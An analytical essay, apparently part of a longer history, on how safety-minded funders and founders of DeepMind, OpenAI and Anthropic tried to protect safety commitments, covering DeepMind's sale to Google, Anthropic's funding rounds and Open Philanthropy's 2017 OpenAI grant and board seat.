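Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. Hassabis first looked for money at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on machines that might surpass people, because the billionaire Peter Thiel funded it. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. He was hardly a safety funder, since he had told the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the technology would take too long to arrive.

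Jaan Tallinn had the opposite worry. He took up AI safety after a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), and went on to invest in DeepMind and sit on its board. In 2023, he said of his strategy, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." The idea is that an investor who cares about safety can press a lab to be careful, while an indifferent one will press only for profit. This works better with a large stake, but Tallinn's fund joined after the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company, which was enough to get a hearing but not to stop a sale.

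Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash, but Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power. Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, welcomed the promise at the time. Three years later, Tallinn told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, other bidders had offered more, and that DeepMind chose Google partly because of the board.

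Outsiders learned about these arrangements slowly.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Google promises an ethics board | By January 2014 | January 2014, through a leak |
| The board convenes | By January 2016 | January 2016 |
| A contract gives the board control of any AGI that DeepMind builds | 2013 or early 2014 | March 2019 |
| Google ends talks on independence for DeepMind | April 2021 | May 2021 |

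### The precedent in March 2017

On 26 January 2017, two months before the OpenAI grant, the Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the ethics board or what they discussed. Hassabis had said a year earlier that the members were mostly being brought up to speed. Nick Bostrom defended the slow pace, saying the board was meant for long-term questions. He said he couldn't think of another small group that had won such a promise from a large buyer.

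A careful funder could have concluded that outsiders cannot check a safety commitment inside a private company, but not that Google had broken this one. A slow but sincere effort would also have produced the silence of 2017, though that is easy to forget after the failure of 2021. In other respects DeepMind looked like a success. Google was paying its bills and letting it stay in London and do research, and AlphaGo had just made it famous.

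The most useful clue for Open Philanthropy was Tallinn's passing remark that he "wasn't privy to the details of the negotiations" with Google, although he had backed DeepMind early and served on its board. Open Philanthropy was about to rely on a board seat for its influence over OpenAI. Tallinn's experience gave it reason to ask which decisions the board would really make, and whether board members would hear about a change of ownership or legal form before the founders had settled it.

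DeepMind was a poorer guide to whether OpenAI would stay a charity. DeepMind had always been a company whose shareholders could sell, whereas nobody could buy OpenAI's nonprofit. In early 2017 a donor could reasonably have expected the nonprofit form to prevent what had happened to DeepMind. The precedent was still partly relevant, because DeepMind had joined Google within four years of its founding despite having money in the bank, and OpenAI would be competing with Google for researchers and computers.

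### How DeepMind's bid for independence failed

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a new unit to study AI's effects on society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) noted that the unit was separate from the promised board, whose members were still unknown.

The first clear public sign that Google could override DeepMind's arrangements came in November 2018, twenty months after the OpenAI grant, when Google absorbed DeepMind's health division. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. The division had its own review panel, whose members were unpaid and free to speak in public, and Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, so the promise about data may have survived in a narrow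 sense, but the division lost its independence.

Hodson reported in March 2019 that the safeguards for AGI were stronger on paper than outsiders had known. An anonymous source told him that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement", which gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. So a funder with excellent contacts in 2017 might have overestimated DeepMind's independence more than a newspaper reader did.

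DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, which suggests they doubted that the contract was enough. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The Wall Street Journal first reported the end of the talks on 21 May, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* preserves part of the report.

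DeepMind's accounts help explain why it lost. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff and made a loss of £282 million, which its owner covered. Its main bargaining power was that its researchers might leave.

The drift continued in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive for what Google called an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the lab was losing more of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from the same year, argues that Google's agreement to let the American military use its models, including for autonomous weapons, is the kind of deal that Hassabis's conditions for selling DeepMind were meant to prevent.

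### The departures from OpenAI

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Within weeks, readers of an online discussion, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, had used Twitter and LinkedIn to work out who else was leaving. They included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan, who had worked on the scaling laws. Anyone could therefore see in early 2021 that the people who knew how to build GPT-3 were leaving together. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reported that at least eleven former OpenAI employees, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, had joined the new company, Anthropic, by June.

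The reasons Anthropic's founders gave for leaving OpenAI have become sharper over time. In May 2021, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) traced the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's $1 billion investment. In March 2022, Daniela Amodei said the founders had simply wanted to bring a group together for a focused "research bet" on steerable and reliable systems, in an interview quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. Dario Amodei later said he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*. By June 2026, he was asking why anyone would argue with people "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

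These accounts could all be true, since people starting a company have more reason to be polite about their last employer than they do five years later, when the two companies are rivals. But safety was not the only issue. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which To Vima republished in 2026, describes years of quarrels over power and credit. It says Amodei kept Greg Brockman off the language-model project, complained that Altman underplayed his contribution, and finally said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and didn't have to work with Brockman.

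According to the same investigation, Amodei had considered quitting as early as autumn 2017, when Brockman raised the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and was close to both Amodeis, so he was well placed to hear about the strain long before the public did.

### Anthropic's first round

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million, one week after the news about DeepMind's failed talks. The sum was nearly as much as donors had given OpenAI's nonprofit in total. Tallinn led the round. The other named investors were Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker concerned with dangers from new technology; James McClave; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

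Tallinn had offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but never put money into it. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about Anthropic. He liked having a lab focused on safety, but said "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed everyone up. He did not take a board seat, and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to share his worries.

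At least one person declined Anthropic's invitation to invest. He did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea, and he doubted that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. His doubt came from Amodei's memo on the "big blob of compute", which he says he had read by 2019, when it was still private. If he remembers correctly, the memo had reached some people outside OpenAI at least a year before GPT-3.

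### What investors knew by 2021

Anthropic's backers had much better public evidence than Open Philanthropy had four years earlier.

| Question | March 2017 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Does more compute reliably improve AI? | Scattered results, such as Baidu's on speech | Published scaling laws, which GPT-3 had borne out |
| Can a laboratory sell a language model? | Nobody had a general one to sell | OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 for eleven months |
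| Can a leading laboratory live on donations? | OpenAI was fifteen months old and still a charity | OpenAI had taken investors and said it needed billions |
| Do safety arrangements survive a corporate owner? | DeepMind's board was secret | Google had refused DeepMind's independence |

With this evidence, an investor could have predicted that Anthropic would need far more money. If the next leading model took ten times GPT-3's estimated $4.6 million of compute, it would cost $46 million, and the one after that would cost $460 million. Anthropic's $124 million would cover salaries and the first model, but not the second. Donors had never given any AI laboratory sums like that, so most of the money would have to come from technology companies or from investors who wanted a return. In 2022, when it had only about 40 staff, Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried,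 the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2023) reported that by September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon.

It was just as easy to foresee that Anthropic would build frontier models and products, because the company had practically announced both. It planned "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems", and Amodei said the company would make systems more capable and then deploy them, though it would concentrate on research "in the immediate term". In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, which became public only in 2026, he had described an ideal company as 75% devoted to the public good and 25% to the market.

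Anthropic's 2021 announcement gave a more accurate idea of what was coming than some of the private signals did. In later conversations, Amodei reportedly left Moskovitz and others with the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of what AI could do, or at least would not release its best models first. Other people who talked to the company remembered only that it intended to think carefully about releases.

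Nobody had good grounds to predict how large Anthropic would become. The first round valued it at about $1 billion, according to the invited investor who refused. When its shares began trading in November 2026, it closed the first day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Even people with access to its accounts did not foresee this. A funding round in May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, nearly three times its valuation three months earlier, George Hammond reported in the *Financial Times*. A funder in 2021 might have given a small probability to Anthropic growing that large, as OpenAI had for itself when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Anthropic had no such cap and its value rose about 1,750-fold, so its first investors made more than 100 times their money unless later share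 issues diluted their stakes by more than 94%.

### The case for and against the 2021 bet

Critics of the investment can argue that its backers funded a repeat of a pattern they had already seen twice. Founders who worry about AI start a laboratory, the research turns out to be expensive, and whoever pays for it gains influence that weakens the original commitments. Tallinn had seen this from the inside at DeepMind. On this view, the backers' names did more harm than their money, because the names reassured talented engineers who cared about safety that this laboratory was a good place to work.

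Defenders can answer that the founders had learned from both cases. Anthropic was a company from the start, so it would not have to break a promise to stay a charity, and it had no parent that could absorb it. Taking its first money from people who cared about AI risk also gave it some time before investors pressed for profit. Tallinn has since argued that the founders could easily have raised the same sum from ordinary venture capitalists, and that he gives more to AI safety when his investments do well.

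The founders' record with GPT-3 makes his claim about venture capital plausible. But if other investors would have supplied the money anyway, the backers neither sped Anthropic up much nor achieved much with their money. The case for their investment then depends on whether they influenced the company's behaviour as shareholders, and Tallinn's own testimony on this is discouraging. In 2023 Anthropic did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, which was organised by the institute he had co-founded. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed", though he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen.

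I put more weight on that admission than on the share price. The new legal form dealt with the problem of broken promises but did nothing about the cost of research, which had pushed the other two laboratories towards large companies.

### Reasoning from two or three laboratories

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from very few cases, gives an idea of how little this history could establish. It first treats every possible underlying rate as equally likely. If something has happened in s of n cases, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen next time as (s + 1) / (n + 2).

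In March 2017 DeepMind was the only clear case of a leading laboratory founded with safety in mind coming to depend on a large technology company, which puts the estimated rate of this happening at 2/3. By May 2021 OpenAI had become the second case, which raises the estimate to 3/4. Both estimates are very uncertain. There is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 16% and 99% after one case, and between 29% and 99% after two. A funder would have learned more from estimating the cost of the next model than from counting laboratories.

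The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and these were not. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic.

The estimate also depends on which laboratories are counted. People compare these three because they became important, and laboratories became important largely by spending heavily. The Allen Institute for AI remained a nonprofit, and Vicarious never reached the front of the field. Including them would lower the estimate for AI laboratories in general, but would change it less for those trying to build the most advanced systems. Open Philanthropy had already placed OpenAI in that smaller group in March 2017, when DeepMind was the only member whose founders had sold their company.

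## What the funders wrote down and could have asked

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published a statement of about 1,700 words explaining why it was backing OpenAI. OpenAI had first approached it about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. Because Open Philanthropy drew up the deal, it could have asked for other terms.

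### The argument for a partnership

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a lab that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought such labs would be essential to making safety research respectable and giving talented people careers in it. At a public event on 6 June 2017, Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy knew how to help build an academic field but had "no idea how to make a difference with industry" (transcript in GiveWell 2017). Google owned DeepMind, so a donor could hardly buy influence there, but OpenAI was a nonprofit and could accept a grant.

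Open Philanthropy expected the money itself to do some good, but its main aim was the partnership with OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work, and he would push for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on future policy problems.

Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* put Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk in 2017 at about $40 million, so about three quarters of the money went to OpenAI. The main justification for a grant this large was that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI was "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important if it did.

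In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of AI arriving that soon at 10% or more. If "fairly likely" means 60%, the grant had about a 6% chance of buying a place inside a decisive organisation. That is like paying $500 million for a place inside an organisation certain to be decisive. The price could be excellent if a director could change what such an organisation did, but the calculation does not estimate whether one could.

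OpenAI's importance might become clear at any point in the next 20 years, but the money would last three, and Open Philanthropy did not say how long Karnofsky would stay on the board. It did write that planning more than ten years ahead is very hard, and that working closely with OpenAI would help it react to whatever happened. That is a good reason to prefer a relationship to a fixed research project, and to want the relationship to last, since a funder that can't predict when the important decisions will come needs to still be involved when they do.

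Karnofsky called the grant "a big risky swing". Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, modelled partly on venture capital, which accepts nine failures out of ten if the tenth project succeeds on a large enough scale. But a grant to an AI laboratory might make the world more dangerous, whereas an investor in a start-up can lose only the money invested. When someone at the June event asked about this risk, Karnofsky replied that he had some concerns, but that it was misleading to picture a race between safety research and research that makes AI more powerful. He thought safety research would become easier as powerful AI got closer, and that much of its value in 2017 lay in building a community of people used to thinking about the problem.

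This was a reasonable position, and it partly explains why Open Philanthropy worried less than its critics about funding OpenAI's ordinary research. But it depends on a laboratory being willing to slow down and use the better safety methods when they arrive, and the laboratory's board would decide whether to do that.

### What the statement left out

Open Philanthropy wrote nothing about how much capital OpenAI might need or whether it might change its legal form. It called OpenAI "a non-profit, founded in 2015" and noted that the grant gave Open Philanthropy no equity. Its questions for later review covered whether the partnership had changed anything, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far OpenAI's leaders and Open Philanthropy agreed about risk, but not how OpenAI would pay for its work.

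Open Philanthropy wrote about money mainly in a remark that OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue other than Open Philanthropy". It disliked providing too large a share of any group's budget, because the group might then depend on it and answer mainly to it, but it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI spent roughly $32 million in 2017, so one yearly payment of $10 million would cover almost a third of that year's costs. Open Philanthropy should have asked how much of the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI had arrived, if it did not already know.

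Outsiders raised that point within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI could not want $30 million very badly if it had a billion, so what it gained was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A reader correctly replied that donors had only pledged the billion and that OpenAI might have far less in the bank. Hoffman answered that, if so, the grant would substantially enlarge an organisation that was increasing the danger. His post is clear evidence that people doubted the bargain in April 2017, though he did not predict that OpenAI would take investors.

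In the same statement, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, but was reassured by a newer OpenAI page that allowed for secrecy on safety grounds. It quoted the page's promise: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". A funder could have asked whether OpenAI would keep this promise if it needed income. The exclusive licence that OpenAI gave Microsoft in 2020 is hard to reconcile with it.

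These gaps do not prove that nobody at Open Philanthropy thought about money or legal structure. Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult". Karnofsky also described an internal form on which staff recorded, for every grant, what could go wrong, what success would look like, how they would decide whether to renew, and what predictions they could make, with probabilities. Somebody may have written on the OpenAI form, for example, that there was a one-in-five chance that OpenAI would have investors by 2020. The completed form would be better evidence of what Open Philanthropy foresaw than anything it has published about the grant.

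Karnofsky had at least considered whether profit would tempt OpenAI's founders. At the June event he said they had good intentions and were "willing to put aside profit opportunities" for them, but his answer left out the founders' costs. Five weeks later Brockman and Musk were privately discussing whether the nonprofit form was still right. Even founders who cared nothing for profit could have needed investors to pay for computers, so the discussion does not show that Karnofsky had misjudged their characters.

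### Advisers who shared a house with the funder

Karnofsky lived with two of a grantee's researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, so he could question them at home, which few funders can do. Open Philanthropy disclosed that they were housemates and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The timing limits what those conversations could have revealed. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it needed billions of dollars, but the surviving letters about this and the first plan for a company date from that summer. If Karnofsky had asked his housemates in March whether OpenAI would become a business, they might have truthfully said that nobody was planning it.

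A question about costs would probably have been more useful. After his work on speech recognition at Baidu, Amodei could have estimated what OpenAI's biggest experiment might cost in three years. Karnofsky could then have asked who would pay if that were ten or a hundred times the present budget. He did not need to believe in scaling to ask this, because OpenAI was already competing with Google for staff and chips. He may have asked in private, which the grant statement would not show.

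The ties could also distort Open Philanthropy's judgement. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisors worked at OpenAI, and people usually think well of the place they have chosen to work.

The same problem affected how Open Philanthropy planned to measure progress. Karnofsky told the June audience that it would count the people working on AI safety and ask its technical advisers how good those people's research was. His example of good research was a new paper whose main authors were those advisers. They had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person watch pairs of short clips and pick the one that looked more like a backflip. The work was important, and similar methods later helped train chatbots, but the advisers were poorly placed to tell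 Open Philanthropy whether its money was going to the best people.

The advisers turned out to be right about OpenAI's technical standing. The ties may have done more harm to Open Philanthropy's thinking about governance, where Amodei and Christiano had no special expertise. It is awkward to ask a housemate's colleagues for a contract that protects you if they change their minds. Disclosing the ties warned readers about this problem but didn't solve it. Open Philanthropy could have asked a lawyer or an experienced nonprofit director with no friends at OpenAI to write the case against the grant.

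### Terms that were open in March 2017

A donor giving $30 million could reasonably have asked for any of the protections below. They would have differed greatly in their usefulness.

| Term | Likely effect by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI returns unspent money if it loses its charitable status | None, because the nonprofit kept that status and created a company under its control |
| OpenAI gives notice before any related company sells shares | Early warning of the plans of 2017 and 2018, and a formal occasion to object |
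| Open Philanthropy chooses who fills its seat for at least ten years | Control over who replaced Karnofsky in 2021, and over that person's successor |
| Each yearly payment depends on a review | A chance to withhold up to $20 million after the talks about a company began |

The first term, a clause about conversion, would have seemed the most natural to a lawyer worried that a charity might turn into a business, but it would have failed because OpenAI did not convert in 2019. A clause against selling the laboratory, which DeepMind's history might have suggested, would also have failed. To write a clause that worked, someone would have had to anticipate a charity that controls a company with outside investors, a structure the founders had not yet designed.

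A right to early notice would have placed little burden on OpenAI. Karnofsky's board seat alone might not have given him such notice, just as a seat on DeepMind's board had not given Tallinn the details of its talks with Google. A written promise would have covered discussions that the founders held among themselves before they brought anything to the board.

The right to fill the board seat for a decade would have matched Open Philanthropy's own argument about the next 20 years. But OpenAI was most likely to refuse that condition, since few organisations want to give a donor lasting power in return for three years of funding. Someone on the funder's side later recalled that Altman had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined at all. If so, Open Philanthropy could not have insisted on much in March 2017. A seat also gives a donor limited protection, because a director has only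 one vote, must serve the nonprofit's mission rather than the donor's wishes, and often can't tell the donor what the board has discussed.

Open Philanthropy sensibly spread its payments over three years. It planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one at the end, but did not say whether a bad yearly review would stop the next payment.

A lawsuit is a poor substitute for settling such matters in advance. Musk asked the court for $134 billion and OpenAI's return to nonprofit form, Legum reported, but he lost because he had sued too late, without a ruling on whether his gifts had carried conditions.

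### Better leverage, and then less

Open Philanthropy probably had the most bargaining power about six months after the grant, when Musk stopped his quarterly donations. Karnofsky already disliked the plan for a company by then, according to a third-hand report from Zilis. Open Philanthropy could have offered more money in exchange for written limits on any future company or a lasting right to name a director.

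One obstacle was that OpenAI's leaders were quarrelling about control and might not have welcomed demands from another party. Karnofsky would also have been bargaining for Open Philanthropy while serving as a director of OpenAI, and using what he had learned in confidence. He could have told OpenAI's board about the conflict and let Cari Tuna, who approved grants alongside him, handle the negotiation. Whether Open Philanthropy tried anything like this is unknown. It completed an internal review of its AI grants in 2017, but Karnofsky's public account of the year mentions OpenAI only as the recipient of $30 million.

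If Open Philanthropy paid on each anniversary of the award, the second $10 million was due in March 2018, while Altman was planning to let large companies invest, and the third in March 2019, the month OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. After the announcement, anyone could ask questions that only a well-connected funder could have asked before. These included who would set the caps for later investors, whether the board could change them, and what would happen if the company ran short of money and an investor wanted more control.

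Withholding the last payment would have been a weak response, because OpenAI had just announced that it would need billions of dollars, and four months later Microsoft invested a hundred times as much as Open Philanthropy gave in a year. The board seat had become more valuable, because the nonprofit's directors now controlled a company with outside investors. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counter the pressure for profit. Open Philanthropy's best use of any influence it had left was therefore to press for rules on how the board chose its members.

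The new structure also meant that Karnofsky's family tie, which had been mainly personal in 2017, could become a financial one. Daniela Amodei had gone to work at OpenAI after the grant, and employees could now hold stakes in the company. Open Philanthropy therefore had a reason to decide in advance who would take his seat if he had to give it up.

### The end of the money and the end of the seat

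The grant's three-year term ended in March 2020. Open Philanthropy had said it would then ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or was becoming one through Open Philanthropy's involvement. It does not seem to have renewed the grant. Its grant page lists a single award, and no later payment or review appears to be public. It has not explained why, but an obvious reason to stop was that another $10 million a year would have made little difference to a laboratory backed by Microsoft, and some of the benefit would have gone to investors.

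In 2020 Open Philanthropy had much better evidence than it had in 2017. OpenAI had published its scaling laws that January and was seeking commercial income. A thorough review that year should have asked how OpenAI would pay for its next few models, what would happen to safety work that delayed a product, and how long Open Philanthropy would keep its board seat now that its payments had stopped.

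Karnofsky kept his seat on OpenAI's board after the funding ended. Loeber notes in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 lists him among eight directors. He resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. The exact date is unknown, but Anthropic had announced its launch in May, so he seems to have stayed on a competitor's board for at least three more months.

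Helen Toner joined the board on 8 September 2021. She worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. No public document gives Open Philanthropy the right to choose Karnofsky's successor, though her background makes it natural to see her as his replacement, and he may well have recommended her. Loeber also records that Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had joined in May, so the board was already changing in other ways.

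Karnofsky later described the grant as having bought a board seat for "a few years", at a crucial early time in OpenAI's development. He left the board about a year before ChatGPT appeared. If Open Philanthropy expected in 2017 that the seat would last only a few years, it agreed to a short period of influence based on an argument about the next two decades.

Toner was one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023. She resigned after he returned, and Hetzner (2024) reported that she later accused him of repeated dishonesty. Any influence Open Philanthropy still had through board members it knew was much weaker after that.

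Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit, but not through Open Philanthropy's old seat.

### The dispute over the grant

The harshest criticism of the grant came in an online argument in 2024. The critic argued that people seldom turn down enormous profits and power, so a laboratory trying to build AGI would by default put progress ahead of safety, whatever its founders had promised. In the critic's view, a donor should have expected this, and everyone involved in recommending the grant should have no further part in decisions about AI safety.

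Funders could have reasoned from the premise about profit and power as easily in 2017 as in 2024, without knowing anything about scaling laws. But the premise supports demanding enforceable terms better than refusing to deal with OpenAI at all, because OpenAI had no shareholders in 2017 and some nonprofits stay nonprofits. The argument also falls well short of justifying the call to exclude everyone involved, since a funder that dismissed people for every bad result would soon have staff who avoided risks.

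Defenders of the grant answer that OpenAI would have existed anyway, which is true, because it was fifteen months old when the grant arrived. It is harder to tell whether the money sped up its work. Someone on the funder's side, who had reread messages from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money and created its company sooner, so the grant may have delayed the turn to investors.

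One critic replied with a simple model in which each $1 million buys an experiment with a 1% chance of a breakthrough. With the roughly $135 million that OpenAI's nonprofit received, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99^135, or about 74%. Without Open Philanthropy's $30 million, it would be 1 − 0.99^105, or about 65%. The 1% is invented, and the nine-point difference disappears if another donor would have replaced the money. Brockman also wrote in his private notes in November 2017 that more money would not have made OpenAI move faster just then, which suggests that the real effect was smaller. Still, the model shows how a grant could speed up a laboratory that was never in danger of closing.

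The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Hoffman had warned that within a year or so people would take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work on AI safety, and critics later argued that this had happened. One defender of the grant guessed that people worried about AI risk who joined OpenAI had brought advanced AI six months to three years closer, far more than $30 million could have done. He thought most of them would have joined without the grant, and that the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made because it had made OpenAI easier to influence. He showed no calculations for these claims.

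There is little evidence that the influence was worth buying. According to the funder's side, Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Another participant remembered Cotra saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them. Boards normally keep their discussions private, so the lack of examples does not show that Karnofsky achieved nothing, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe that his influence was worth $30 million. OpenAI's best-known early safety work does not settle the question, because Christiano and Amodei were already at the laboratory when the funder made the grant.

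People's verdicts on the grant have also changed with the news, although later events couldn't change what Open Philanthropy knew in March 2017. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years, and one defender wrote that the grant seemed to have worked. On 18 November, the day after the board dismissed Altman, another person thought the grant might prove to be a major blunder or one of the best decisions ever made. After Altman returned, critics cited the board's failure as proof that the board seat had been worthless. If he had stayed away, as many people then thought possible, the same critics might have credited the grant with putting safety-minded people in a position to act.

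Objections made before the outcome was known deserve more weight. Hoffman made one such objection. Another critic says he had argued since 2018 that trying to influence laboratories from inside would fail because of their incentives. Karnofsky said in June 2017 that Open Philanthropy had discussed the advantages and drawbacks extensively with MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute before making the grant, but he did not say what they had advised.
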